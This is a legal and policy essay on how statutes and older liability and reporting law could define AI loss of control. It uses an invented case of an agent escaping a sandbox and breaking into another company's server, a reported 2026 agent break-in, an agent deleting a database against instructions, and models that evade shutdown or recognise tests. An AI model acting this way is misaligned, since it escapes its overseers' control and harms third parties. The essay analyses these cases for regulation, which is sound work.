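# Defining AI loss of control by type of event or by size of harm in law

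## Three ways a law can define AI loss of control

In AI law and policy, loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the direction or restraint of the people responsible for it. US legislators, EU regulators and several of the companies that build the most capable systems have included loss of control in their rules, but they define it differently. The definition determines who has to do what, and how early. Some rules apply as soon as tests show that a model could escape supervision, some apply when a model does escape, and some apply only when the escape has injured or killed someone.

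### The systems, and what it means to control them

The rules concern general-purpose AI models, which learn from large amounts of text, images and other data and can handle many kinds of task. The most capable are called frontier models, but the term has no fixed technical meaning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, uses "frontier AI" loosely for particularly capable general-purpose AI. A statute needs a definition that officials can check. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later rounds of training. The amount of computation used in training is only an indirect measure of how dangerous a model is.

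Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, which determine the model's output for a given input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model, so a developer that switches off its own machines does not stop copies running elsewhere.

An AI agent is a model that developers have connected to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer's controls. It plans a step, takes it, checks the result and plans the next one, with little human help. Developers often test agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits things like internet access to contain anything that goes wrong. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a system's affordances, meaning what its surroundings make it able to do, from its permissions, meaning what people have authorized it to do. A sandbox with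 a badly configured network connection, for example, gives an agent an affordance that it has no permission to use.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Directing a model means giving it instructions and limits that it follows. Modifying it means changing its weights, tools or instructions so that the change takes effect. Shutting it down means ending every running copy. These abilities can fail separately. An agent may ignore a limit but still stop when an engineer ends its process. A thief may have full control of a stolen model that the developer cannot shut down. Drafters have noticed the problem of copies. When the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee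 analyzed an earlier version of the California bill, it described an amendment that would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model "under their control", which excludes any copy the developer no longer controls.

Published definitions of loss of control differ on how complete the loss must be. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for scenarios in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, accepts that a chatbot getting round one of its guardrails is technically a loss-of-control event. Stix and colleagues reviewed the AI literature and the usage of older safety-critical fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and found no common definition in either. A statute that uses the term without defining it therefore leaves a court or an agency to choose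 from a very wide range of meanings.

### Capability, event and harm

Suppose that a developer is testing how well an agent can find security flaws. The agent runs in a sandbox. On Monday morning it finds a misconfigured connection, reaches the internet, breaks into another company's server and copies some files. On Tuesday morning an engineer notices the traffic and ends the run. Nobody is hurt, and the server keeps working. (The case is invented, and much simpler than the break-in that OpenAI's agents carried out at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.)

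A law on AI loss of control can begin to apply at different stages in the sequence that Wei and Heim (2025) set out in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. The first stage is a hazard, which is a condition of the system itself. The hazard becomes a situation when the system comes into contact with the outside world. The next stage is an event, which is a near miss if it could have caused harm but did not, and a harm event if it did.

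A capability threshold addresses the hazard, because it applies when tests show what a model could do, before the model has done it. In the invented case, such a rule would have applied before Monday if earlier tests had shown that the model could break into servers unaided. The rule depends entirely on the tests, and Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous capability can go unnoticed. If the tests had missed the model's ability to break into servers, the escape would have been the first evidence that the rule should have applied.

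An event trigger applies once a listed kind of event happens, whatever harm follows, so the result depends on the list. If the list includes an agent leaving its test environment, the rule applies on Monday morning. If it requires unauthorized access to someone else's computer, the rule applies a little later the same day. If it requires that humans can no longer shut the system down, the rule may never apply, because the engineer's command worked the first time she gave it. But for a day, nobody knew there was anything to shut down, and a law that says only "loss of control" leaves unclear whether people control something they could stop but do not know about.

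A harm trigger applies only once injury, death or damage has occurred. If the law requires death or bodily injury, the case doesn't qualify. It is harder to say whether the case counts as property damage, because the other company still has its files but has lost their secrecy and will be paying investigators for some time.

Legislators can attach a magnitude threshold, a minimum number of casualties or dollars of damage, to any of these triggers. With a harm trigger, officials count the deaths or damage that occurred, whereas with a capability threshold or an event trigger, someone has to estimate the deaths or damage that the model, or the particular escape, could have caused.

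| Trigger | Result in the invented case | Result if the law adds a threshold of more than 50 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Applies before Monday, if tests revealed the hacking skill | Applies only if the skill could plausibly lead to more than 50 deaths |
| Event trigger | Applies on Monday, if the list includes leaving a sandbox or breaking into a computer | Applies only if this escape could plausibly have led to more than 50 deaths |
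| Harm trigger | Does not apply if the law requires injury; arguable if it counts damage to property | Does not apply |

Forecasts are usually easier to dispute than tallies. The developer in the invented case could point out that the agent took only routine commercial files. A regulator could reply that the same agent might have broken into a hospital's systems. They could agree on everything that happened on Monday and still disagree about whether the case meets the threshold.

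### Four jobs for a legal definition

A definition has no effect until a law uses it to trigger a duty or power. For loss of control, there are mainly four: the law may require the developer to write a safety plan, require the developer to report what happened, permit the government to issue an emergency order (for example, to shut a system down), or impose liability, a duty to pay for the damage. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, make the general point that the definition of an incident affects what people monitor, report and investigate, and determines the obligations and liabilities of everyone in the supply chain.

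Timing rules out some combinations of definition and duty. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, observes that different quantities become measurable at different times, and that a law will have difficulty imposing a duty that falls due before anyone can measure the quantity it depends on. A developer has to write a safety plan before an accident, so the law cannot wait for an injury to require one. A capability threshold is a much better trigger. A forecast of how much harm each failure could cause is also useful, because the developer can use it to decide which failures to plan for.

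Reporting is less burdensome than most other duties, and much of its value is in early warning. That favors an event trigger broad enough to include near misses. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries track near misses as part of their systems for detecting trouble, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) compares governance arrangements partly by whether reporting explicitly covers near misses and the precursors of major risks.

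A serious objection to event triggers is that they can cover too many cases. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that over-inclusive criteria, which cover cases the rule's purpose gives no reason to cover, can make important information hard to find among irrelevant reports. It recommends starting with a tightly defined set of harms and widening it with experience. If developers had to report every chatbot that got round a guardrail, the office receiving the reports would learn very little from them. But this objection applies more to a loose list of events than to event triggers in general. The trigger "an agent gained unauthorized access to another company's computer" does not require injury, and it is far narrower than "a model did something it should not have".

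How the government uses reports also matters. Wei and Heim found that systems for learning from accidents and systems for holding companies to account tend to need opposite designs, because people who fear a fine are less willing to report. A company that fears a fine also has a strong reason to read the definition narrowly. Broad wording causes fewer problems where reports are confidential and carry no penalty.

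Emergency orders carry different risks. Shutting down a widely used system on a false alarm could be very expensive, while an order issued only after the first deaths may come too late to prevent others. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) deliberately limits its definition to catastrophic and existential cases, on the ground that these "merit different treatment and urgency". An event trigger combined with a forecast of very large harm seems to suit this power best, although the official making the forecast may have only hours to do it; in the invented case, there would have been nothing left to order by Tuesday afternoon.

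Liability to pay compensation requires a loss, so it needs a harm trigger. The company whose server the agent entered, for example, might recover the cost of its investigation. A magnitude threshold makes little sense here, because an injured person's claim is equally good however many others were hurt, and the size of the loss already determines the size of the payment. Fines and criminal penalties do not need a harm trigger, because a legislature can impose them for creating a danger even if no harm results.

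Sidhu and colleagues point out that differing definitions across jurisdictions cause friction, because each one sets obligations and someone has to reconcile them. The developer in the invented case, for example, would have to compare statutes. This is a good reason for neighboring states to use the same wording for the same job, but a much weaker reason for a single state to use one wording for all four jobs, provided that each definition has its own name. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* similarly concludes that thresholds in general should follow the purpose of the regulation, and that no single metric suits every purpose.

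### Whether the laws attach a casualty count

Some legal texts on AI list loss of control as a kind of catastrophe without attaching a number of casualties to it. The European code defines it in terms of directing, modifying and shutting down AI, and gives no number. The definition in a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which Stix and colleagues quote, also has no number. It lists conduct such as breaking operators' rules or subverting a shutdown mechanism.

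California's statute is the easiest to misread because it sets different harm thresholds for loss of control in two definitions. It lists a model evading the control of its developer or user under "catastrophic risk", which requires a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Developers' safety plans must address risks of that size. The duty to report depends on a different term, "critical safety incident", which includes loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, so a single injury is enough.

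Short summaries tend to omit this structure. *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview by the law firm ZwillGen, lists "loss of control over the system" as a separate reportable outcome, alongside death and serious injury. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* includes evading control in a list of "dangerous capabilities" and gives the casualty and dollar figures separately, in a sentence about developers' duties. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* correctly describes the law as concerning mass harm above the stated figures, with escape from the developer's control as one way a model might cause it. The bill's history may explain some of the confusion. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, late amendments folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into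 catastrophic risk and narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm.

California's loss-of-control clause, as enacted, would not cover the agent that spent a day on another company's server, because nobody was hurt. Another clause, on models that deceive their developers, can apply before anyone is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The count of 50 therefore applies again, this time to predicted harm.

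## Older law on escaping hazards and endangerment

Courts and legislatures dealt with dangerous things getting loose long before AI existed, mostly through rules that don't depend on how many people were hurt. Strict liability makes people who keep certain hazards pay for the damage those hazards cause, even if they were careful. Endangerment offenses punish people for putting others in danger, whether or not anyone is hurt. Writers on AI law have proposed applying both to developers.

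### Liability for things that escape

The English rule comes from the House of Lords' decision in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks, who owned a mill, hired an engineer and a contractor to build a reservoir near Thomas Fletcher's mine. The engineer and contractor noticed disused mine shafts under the site, filled with soil and rubbish, but took too little care over them. The mill owners apparently did not know about the shafts. When the reservoir was at least partly full, the water broke through the shafts, ran along the old workings and flooded Fletcher's mine.

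The Lords made the mill owners pay, although the owners had not been careless themselves. The judges adopted the rule Justice Blackburn had stated in the court below, that a person who brings onto his land "anything likely to do mischief if it escapes" keeps it at his own risk and must pay for the damage that naturally follows if it gets out. Lord Cranworth added that the person's precautions make no difference. Lord Cairns confined the rule to "non-natural" uses of land, so an owner was not responsible for water that had simply collected on his land. Blackburn allowed a few excuses, such as the victim's own fault and perhaps an act of God.

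The rule sets no minimum amount of damage. One flooded mine was enough, although the judges who made the rule had good reason to think about mass death. In the House of Lords' *Transco plc v. Stockport Metropolitan Borough Council* (2003), Lord Bingham wrote that two catastrophic reservoir failures, in 1852 and 1864, must have been vividly in their minds. He also required that the defendant recognized, or ought to have recognized, an "exceptionally high risk of danger or mischief" if the thing escaped, however unlikely an escape seemed. This is a kind of magnitude test, but it concerns the harm the thing could do, and a judge can apply it without a number.

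*Transco* involved a near miss. A water pipe failed in a block of flats, and the water washed away an embankment that supported a high-pressure gas main. The gas company shored up the main before it cracked, then sued the council that owned the flats for the cost. Despite the scale of the explosion that might have followed, the company lost, because piping water to flats is an ordinary thing to do and nobody would have thought it especially hazardous.

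The rule requires an escape even when someone has died. In *Read v J Lyons and Co Ltd* (decided by the Lords in 1946, officially reported in 1947), a shell exploded inside a munitions factory. According to Lloyd's Law Reports' *Read v. J. Lyons & Co., Ltd* (1946), it killed one man and injured several people, including the plaintiff, a government inspector. She did not allege negligence, and she lost because nothing had left the factory. The Lords defined an escape as movement from a place that the defendant occupies or controls to one "outside his occupation or control". Bingham later concluded that the rule does not cover death or personal injury, because it protects only interests in land.

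The Lords narrowed the rule again in *Cambridge Water Company* (1994). Solvent from a tannery had seeped into the ground and contaminated a water company's borehole about 1.3 miles away. Nobody at the tannery could reasonably have foreseen that kind of damage when the tannery was using the solvent, so it did not have to pay. *Reasonable Foreseeability of Harm as an Element of Nuisance* explains that the escape itself need not be foreseeable, only the type of damage that would follow from one. By analogy, an AI developer could not defend itself by showing that its sandbox had looked secure. It would have to show that nobody had reason to expect that type of harm from such a model, which becomes harder after each publicized incident.

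Another part of the judgment could limit how the rule applies to copied model weights. Solvent was still leaking from pools deep under the tannery when the case reached the Lords, and by then the danger was well known. But Lord Goff refused to impose strict liability for the continuing leak, because the solvent had "passed beyond the control" of the tannery before anyone could have foreseen the harm. On the same reasoning, a developer that published its weights before anyone knew of a particular danger would not be liable under this rule for what the copies did later, because they were already beyond its control.

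Goff also thought that Parliament was better placed than the courts to impose strict liability for high-risk operations, because a statute can identify the activities and set precise criteria. Bingham agreed. For AI, their reasoning is an argument for a statutory list of events or activities over a general rule about dangerous software.

### American rules on animals and dangerous activities

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practicing lawyers, writes the Restatements of Torts, which set out the common law as a series of rules. American courts often follow them. Section 519 of the second Restatement, which appears in vLex's *Section 16.3 The Restatement* (2016), covers harm to people as well as to land and possessions. It can apply even if nothing leaves the defendant's property.

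Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, a class handout, reproduces the newer rules. Under section 20 of the third Restatement, anyone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity is strictly liable for the physical harm that results. An activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common usage and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Blasting is the usual example. One of the handout's questions for students involves a farmer who burns straw in the fields, when such fires spread to a neighbor's land about one time in ten even with every reasonable precaution.

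Section 22 makes the owner of a wild animal strictly liable for the physical harm it causes. The animal must belong to a category that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely to injure someone unless restrained. Section 23 extends the rule to any other animal whose owner knows, or has reason to know, that it is unusually dangerous for its kind, if that dangerous tendency causes the harm. Under California's standard jury instruction, in Justia's *CACI No. 461. Strict Liability for Injury Caused by Wild Animal* (2003), the owner is liable no matter how carefully they guarded the animal, but the plaintiff must still prove harm. Under these rules, the owner of a tiger that escapes and returns to its cage without harming anyone is not liable.

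### Crimes of endangerment

The American Law Institute also wrote the Model Penal Code (1962), a template for state criminal law. Section 211.2 makes it a misdemeanor to recklessly engage in conduct that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury". The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Recklessly endangering another person* uses the same words. The offense doesn't require an injury or danger to more than one person. Under the code, people act recklessly when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. The code presumes both recklessness and danger when someone knowingly points a gun at another person, even if the person holding it believes it is unloaded.

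New York's offense is a little narrower than Pennsylvania's. Public.Law's *N.Y. Penal Law Section 120.20* requires conduct that creates "a substantial risk of serious physical injury to another person", while Pennsylvania's offense also covers conduct that "may" put someone in danger.

German criminal law distinguishes concrete from abstract endangerment, and its drunk-driving offences illustrate both. Section 315c of the German Criminal Code, which covers concrete endangerment, punishes a driver who is unfit through alcohol and thereby endangers another person's life or health, or property of significant value. The prosecutor has to identify a particular person or thing and show a near-accident in which only chance prevented the harm. Section 316, which covers abstract endangerment, punishes driving while unfit, whether or not anyone else was on the road. The legislature has decided that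 this conduct is dangerous in general, so the court does not ask whether it was dangerous in the particular case. Section 315c's property threshold, which German courts have set in the hundreds of euros, excludes trivial cases but does not single out catastrophes.

| Rule | Fault | Actual damage | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rylands v Fletcher* | Not required | Required, to an interest in land, after an escape | The thing must be exceptionally dangerous if it escapes |
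| American strict liability for dangerous activities and wild animals | Not required | Physical harm required | The activity or type of animal must be dangerous |
| Reckless endangerment | Recklessness required | Not required | Danger of death or serious injury to another person |
| German concrete endangerment (section 315c) | Intent or negligence required | Not required | A particular person or valuable property must have been in danger |
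| German abstract endangerment (section 316) | Intent or negligence required | Not required | The legislature presumes it from the conduct |

A victim suing under strict liability must prove damage but not fault, while a prosecutor in an endangerment case does not have to prove damage but usually has to prove a culpable state of mind and a danger to people. If a careful developer's AI model escapes and does no damage, neither strict liability nor endangerment applies.

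A legislature can drop both requirements. English law has long made it a crime to cause polluting matter to enter a river. In *Alphacell v Woodward* (1972) the House of Lords upheld the conviction of a paper manufacturer whose tanks had overflowed, although the prosecution had not proved negligence. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) uses the law on escaping chemicals to make a case for similar offenses for developers whose agents escape their control or safeguards and create serious risks to society. It also gives the counterargument that researchers are already trying to make AI safe. Ways around models' safeguards still exist after more than twenty years of research, so a developer might be able to comply only by not running the model.

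### Strict liability for AI developers

The best-known proposals to apply strict liability to AI come from the law professor Gabriel Weil. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI development to blasting and to keeping a pet tiger. If the comparison holds, a victim would not have to prove that the developer was careless, as current law requires. Weil's summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, identifies this requirement as one of two gaps in current law.

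The other gap concerns harm too large to compensate. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes after which compensation would not be feasible, because the developer might be bankrupt or there might be no working courts. Ordinary damages therefore give a developer too little reason to avoid such catastrophes. Weil proposes adding punitive damages when a model causes a smaller harm that a court can deal with, so that the developer pays for the expected catastrophic harm in advance.

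Suppose, for example, that releasing a model carries a 1 in 100 chance of an accident costing $10 million and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected cost is $100,000 for the accident and $10 million for the catastrophe. If the developer will only ever pay for the accident, it has reason to spend up to $100,000 on precautions. To make it account for the other $10 million, a court would have to add $1 billion to the award each time the accident occurred, because the accident happens in only one release in 100.

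In this example, the punitive damages are 100 times the ordinary damages. The US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards much above a single-digit ratio are constitutional, so a court would need a reason to treat AI differently. The court would also need to estimate the chance of catastrophe. A tenfold underestimate would lower the award by about $900 million, and a tenfold overestimate would raise it by about $9 billion. Another objection is that developers might work hard to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. Weil accepts that this could happen and would base the punitive damages heavily on whether preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large risk.

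Weil's scheme has no casualty threshold. The size of the possible catastrophe affects how much the developer pays, but a modest harm is enough to bring a claim. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil discusses suits over disasters that were nearly catastrophic. An escape that caused no harm would not support a suit. A more recent version of the plan, in Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), also includes compulsory insurance that would apply before any accident and increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

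*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), from the advocacy group the Future of Life Institute, summarizes a model bill that treats frontier AI development as ultrahazardous only when a model causes catastrophic harm. The bill defines such harm as at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over 12 months. By contrast, the older law treats blasting as abnormally dangerous before the charge goes off, and a single injury is enough for a claim.

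The threshold has odd results. If a model caused an accident that killed 60 people and did nothing else on the list, their families would still have to prove negligence or a defect under existing law, but the families of 160 victims would not. Yet one of the institute's main arguments for strict liability is that victims cannot see a developer's internal design and safety choices, and this is equally true for the family of a single victim. The threshold keeps everyday chatbot injuries out of the strict regime, but a narrower list of covered events could do so too. The bill handles copied weights better, because a developer that releases them would remain strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years, even after losing control of the copies.

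Nuclear law offers a precedent for a threshold of this kind. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) draws on it to propose that developers alone should bear strict liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", up to a cap that would keep the risk insurable. American law has a similar category, the "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", in which the operator gives up most of its defenses. It requires a substantial release of radiation or radioactive material and substantial damage beyond the site. The damage requirement is met if, for example, five or more people die or are hospitalized. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the most famous reactor accident in American history, did not qualify.

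Critics have also attacked strict liability for AI in general. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classes AI as a platform technology, like electricity, and says that American law largely protects providers of such technologies from liability for misuse. It also warns that any liability regime for frontier AI would probably become strict in practice. This objection is strongest where a customer uses a model to do harm, and much weaker where an agent escapes during the developer's own test, because no customer has misused the model.

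The Restatement's wording also causes difficulties. A court would have to decide whether the activity is using AI, which is common, or training frontier models, which only a few companies do. It might also find that ordinary care could have prevented the accident. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), about a chemical spill at a railyard near Chicago, Judge Richard Posner rejected strict liability largely for that reason. An escape through a misconfigured network connection likewise looks like a case for negligence law. Section 20 covers only physical harm, so a company whose files an agent copied might recover nothing under it unless a court or legislature extended the rule to digital losses.

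Even some supporters of liability doubt that it should be the main way to govern AI. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, writing in Lawfare, saw it as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability directly addresses the central problem that developers create risks for other people. The doubters have the better case for the harmless escapes at issue here, because a court has no damages to award.

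### Endangerment charges against AI developers

Applying endangerment law to AI would not require proof that damage had occurred, but few people have worked out how to do it. *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, a blog post by a non-lawyer, suggests that building AI that might go rogue resembles doing shoddy work on a bridge or failing to restrain a dangerous pet. It also gives the main reason for doubt, which is that American courts are reluctant to speculate about what might kill people and prefer cases where similar conduct has already killed people.

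Prosecutors would also have difficulty proving the required state of mind. An analysis in Just Security observes that the unpredictability of generative AI may shield developers from liability for crimes that require acting knowingly or willfully. Recklessness is easier to prove because it requires awareness of a risk rather than of the outcome, and a developer that has published warnings about its models escaping would struggle to deny knowing of the risk. The prosecutor would still have to show that taking the risk was unjustifiable and a gross departure from proper conduct, and a developer with a serious safety program would have a good defense on that point. Using published warnings as evidence could also discourage other developers from publishing them.

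Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, concluded that no existing offense squarely fit the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. A person who did what the AI agents did would have committed several crimes, but an AI system is not a legal person, and convicting a company normally requires a human with a guilty mind. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has proposed treating an AI system's conduct as the conduct of the firm that controls it and benefits from it. Slabe objects that the firm's precautions would then not affect its guilt.

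Slabe would instead make it a crime for a company to develop and deploy an AI system that causes harm above a statutory threshold, unless the company proves that it took reasonable precautions. Deployment would include internal use. He rejects strict criminal liability because convicting a careful company would weaken the condemnation that a conviction expresses, and might deter useful work. His offense requires harm, so it is not an endangerment offense. He does not say how high the threshold should be, but he describes the damage in the July incidents as contained, so they might not qualify unless the threshold were low.

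### The boundary, and the person in danger

It is easy to tell whether water has left a reservoir, but the boundary for an AI agent could be the sandbox, the developer's own network or the edge of somebody else's computer. Under the definition in *Read*, an agent that left the sandbox but reached only the developer's own machines would not have escaped. That definition makes sense for compensation, because the developer would bear its own loss, but much less sense for early warning, because a regulator would want to know that the sandbox had failed.

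It is also unclear what has to cross the boundary. In the invented case, the agent broke into another company's server by sending commands over a network, while its weights stayed on the developer's computers. The old rule can cover this, because Blackburn's examples included fumes drifting from a neighbor's factory, where the source stays in place. Copying weights is harder to fit under the rule, because the original stays on the developer's premises while the copy can keep working elsewhere.

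Land is a poor boundary for defining escape, because developers often run models in data centers that belong to others. It seems better to say that an agent escapes when it uses a computer that nobody permitted it to use. But a definition based on escape still misses some losses of control. If a company gives an agent full access to its customer database and the agent deletes the database against instructions, the agent has acted outside its operator's direction, but it hasn't escaped, because it used only systems it had permission to use.

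The animal rules fit agents better in one respect, because an agent, like an animal but unlike water, may look for a way out. Section 23 seems closer than section 22, the wild animal rule usually used for the comparison. Section 22 requires a type of animal that is likely to injure people unless restrained, and most frontier models have not been shown to meet that description. Under section 23, if tests show that a model can break into servers unaided, its developer has reason to know of a dangerous tendency, much as the owner of a dog that has bitten people does. The test result would then work like a capability threshold, although the developer would be liable only if that ability caused physical harm.

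To prove endangerment, a prosecutor has to identify the people at risk. That agent took only commercial files, so it is hard to name anyone it put in danger of death or serious injury. If it had entered a hospital's network and interfered with the equipment, the prosecutor could point to the patients. For concrete endangerment, German law would also require evidence that a particular patient escaped harm only by luck. Investigators might not be able to establish that from computer logs.

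An abstract endangerment offense would avoid the problem. A legislature could, for example, ban running an agent on a machine with open internet access if the agent can break into servers unaided. The prosecutor would have to prove the capability and the connection, and at least negligence if the offense followed the German model, but would not need a victim. Such an offense would cover many runs in which the agent did nothing wrong, just as section 316 covers drunk drivers who get home safely. Legislators could rely on a long record of crashes when they banned drunk driving. The record of escaped agents is much shorter, and much of it consists of near misses that the law may not require anyone to report.

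## Older reporting laws that count events before harm

Regulators of older hazards require reports of near misses. British employers must report some scaffold collapses that hurt nobody, and an American laboratory that loses a vial of anthrax must report the loss even if it later finds the vial. These rules are event triggers, and each excludes trivial events in its own way.

### Five definitions

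*The Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations 2013* (RIDDOR) set out the British duty in a sentence that doesn't mention harm: "Where there is a dangerous occurrence, the responsible person must follow the reporting procedure." A schedule lists the types of occurrence. *Dangerous occurrences*, guidance from the workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, describes them as incidents "with a high potential to cause death or serious injury". For many types, the drafters judged that potential in advance and set a physical threshold. The collapse of a substantial part of a scaffold counts if the scaffold is more than 5 metres high, and contact with an uninsulated overhead power line counts if the voltage is above 200 volts. If an industrial radiography source fails to return to its shielded position, the employer generally has to report it whether or not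 anyone was exposed.

Aviation relies on a general description. Annex 13 to the international convention on civil aviation defines a serious incident as one "involving circumstances indicating that there was a high probability of an accident". Malta's air accident bureau (BAAI) reproduces an older wording, "an accident nearly occurred", in *Important Definitions Taken from ICAO Annex 13*, with a note that an accident and a serious incident differ only in the result. States must investigate serious incidents to aircraft above 2,250 kg, a threshold based on the aircraft's weight rather than on casualties. A working paper published by ICAO, the UN agency responsible for the annex, warns that each state in practice decides how to classify incidents, so some serious incidents may never be investigated.

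Hong Kong's accident investigators, the AAIA, make that judgment by taking the most credible way the incident could have become an accident and asking how effective the remaining defences were. An accident may have been highly probable if there were "few or no safety defences remaining". In the invented case of the agent that spent a day on another company's server, the main remaining defence was the chance that an engineer would notice.

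American nuclear plants have between one and eight hours to notify the regulator, depending on the event. The eight-hour list in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* includes serious degradation of the plant's "principal safety barriers". It also includes any condition that "could have prevented the fulfillment of the safety function" of the systems needed to shut down the reactor, remove leftover heat, control radioactive material or limit an accident. An operator who discovers during maintenance that the shutdown system would not have worked must report it, even if nobody had needed the system. A single failed component does not count if a backup in the same system could have done its job. A similar rule for AI would require a developer to report finding that its shutdown command did not work, even if the model had done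 nothing wrong.

The rule for dangerous pathogens and toxins, called "select agents" in American law, is stricter. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification of theft, loss, or release*, a laboratory must immediately report a theft or loss "even if the select agent or toxin is subsequently recovered". Oklahoma State University's *Notification for Theft, Loss, Release, or Destruction* describes a release as a worker's exposure or an escape "outside of the primary barriers of the biocontainment area". A release of any quantity must be reported, although the matching rule for plant diseases in the Code of Federal Regulations requires the laboratory to estimate how much got out. A minimum would make little sense for a pathogen, because a few cells can multiply into an outbreak, and stolen model weights raise the same problem.

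Refineries and chemical plants count losses of primary containment. The term comes from Recommended Practice 754, a voluntary standard published by the American Petroleum Institute, the US oil and gas industry's trade association. The institute's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022) defines such a loss as "an unplanned or uncontrolled release of any material from primary containment". Primary containment is the tank, pipe or other equipment designed to hold the material. The standard sorts reportable releases into Tier 1, the more serious, and Tier 2.

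Most of these systems receive a manageable number of reports. American refineries reported 234 Tier 2 events in 2024, according to the American Petroleum Institute's *API Process Safety Event (PSE) Public Reporting*, and its rates imply about 90 Tier 1 events. RIDDOR receives many more reports because it also covers injuries and diseases. The Health and Safety Executive's *Cost-benefits detailed analysis* gives a total of 94,632 for 2024/25, most of them about injuries.

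| Regime | What must fail | Quantity attached | Harm needed | Reports a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British dangerous occurrences | A listed structure, machine or means of containment | For some types, such as 5 metres or 200 volts | No | Some of the 94,632 RIDDOR reports |
| Aviation serious incidents | Most or all of the defences against an accident | Aircraft above 2,250 kg, for compulsory investigation | No | Depends on how each state classifies incidents |
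| US nuclear notifications | A principal safety barrier or a safety function | None for barriers and safety functions | No | Roughly a few hundred |
| US select agents | Custody of the agent, or the primary biocontainment barrier | None | No | Roughly 200, mostly releases |
| Chemical loss of containment | The tank, pipe or vessel | Kilograms released within an hour | Not if enough hazardous material escapes | About 90 in Tier 1 and 234 in Tier 2 (US refineries, 2024) |

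### Grading a chemical release by its size

The chemical standard bases its threshold on the amount released rather than on harm to victims. A company looks up the hazard class of the material that escaped, then compares the largest amount released in any one-hour period with the threshold for that class.

| Material | Tier 1 outdoors | Tier 1 indoors | Tier 2 outdoors | Tier 2 indoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
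| Most toxic class, fatal if inhaled | 5 kg | 0.5 kg | 0.5 kg | 0.25 kg |
| Flammable gas | 500 kg | 50 kg | 50 kg | 25 kg |
| Liquid with a flash point between 23 and 60 °C | 2,000 kg | 200 kg | 200 kg | 100 kg |

Suppose an outdoor pipe leaks 600 kg of flammable gas in an hour and the wind disperses it. Nobody is hurt and nothing burns, but the leak is a Tier 1 event, as a fatal explosion would be. A 60 kg leak would be Tier 2 outdoors and Tier 1 indoors, where gas can build up close to people. A 20 kg leak would normally be in neither tier.

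A release of any size is also Tier 1 if it kills someone, injures a worker badly enough to miss work, puts an outsider in hospital, leads officials to order an evacuation, or causes at least $100,000 in direct fire or explosion damage. Steam and hot water have no threshold quantity, so a steam leak counts only if it has consequences like these. The standard therefore requires harm for fairly safe materials but not for dangerous ones. An AI law could do the same, for example by requiring developers to report an ordinary chatbot's misbehavior only if it injures someone, but to report any escape by a model that can break into servers unaided.

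The amount released is a useful measure because engineers can estimate it soon afterwards without guessing what might have happened next. To predict deaths from the 600 kg leak, they would have to make assumptions about the wind, sources of ignition and who was nearby. Experts did have to forecast harm to decide that 5 kg of one substance was as worrying as 500 kg of another. But they set these thresholds in advance, for every plant, and a company can't reargue them after an accident.

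American law uses the same method. Under the Superfund statute of 1980, the person in charge of a facility must immediately report the release of a listed substance above a set quantity. For chlorine, that quantity is 10 pounds released within 24 hours.

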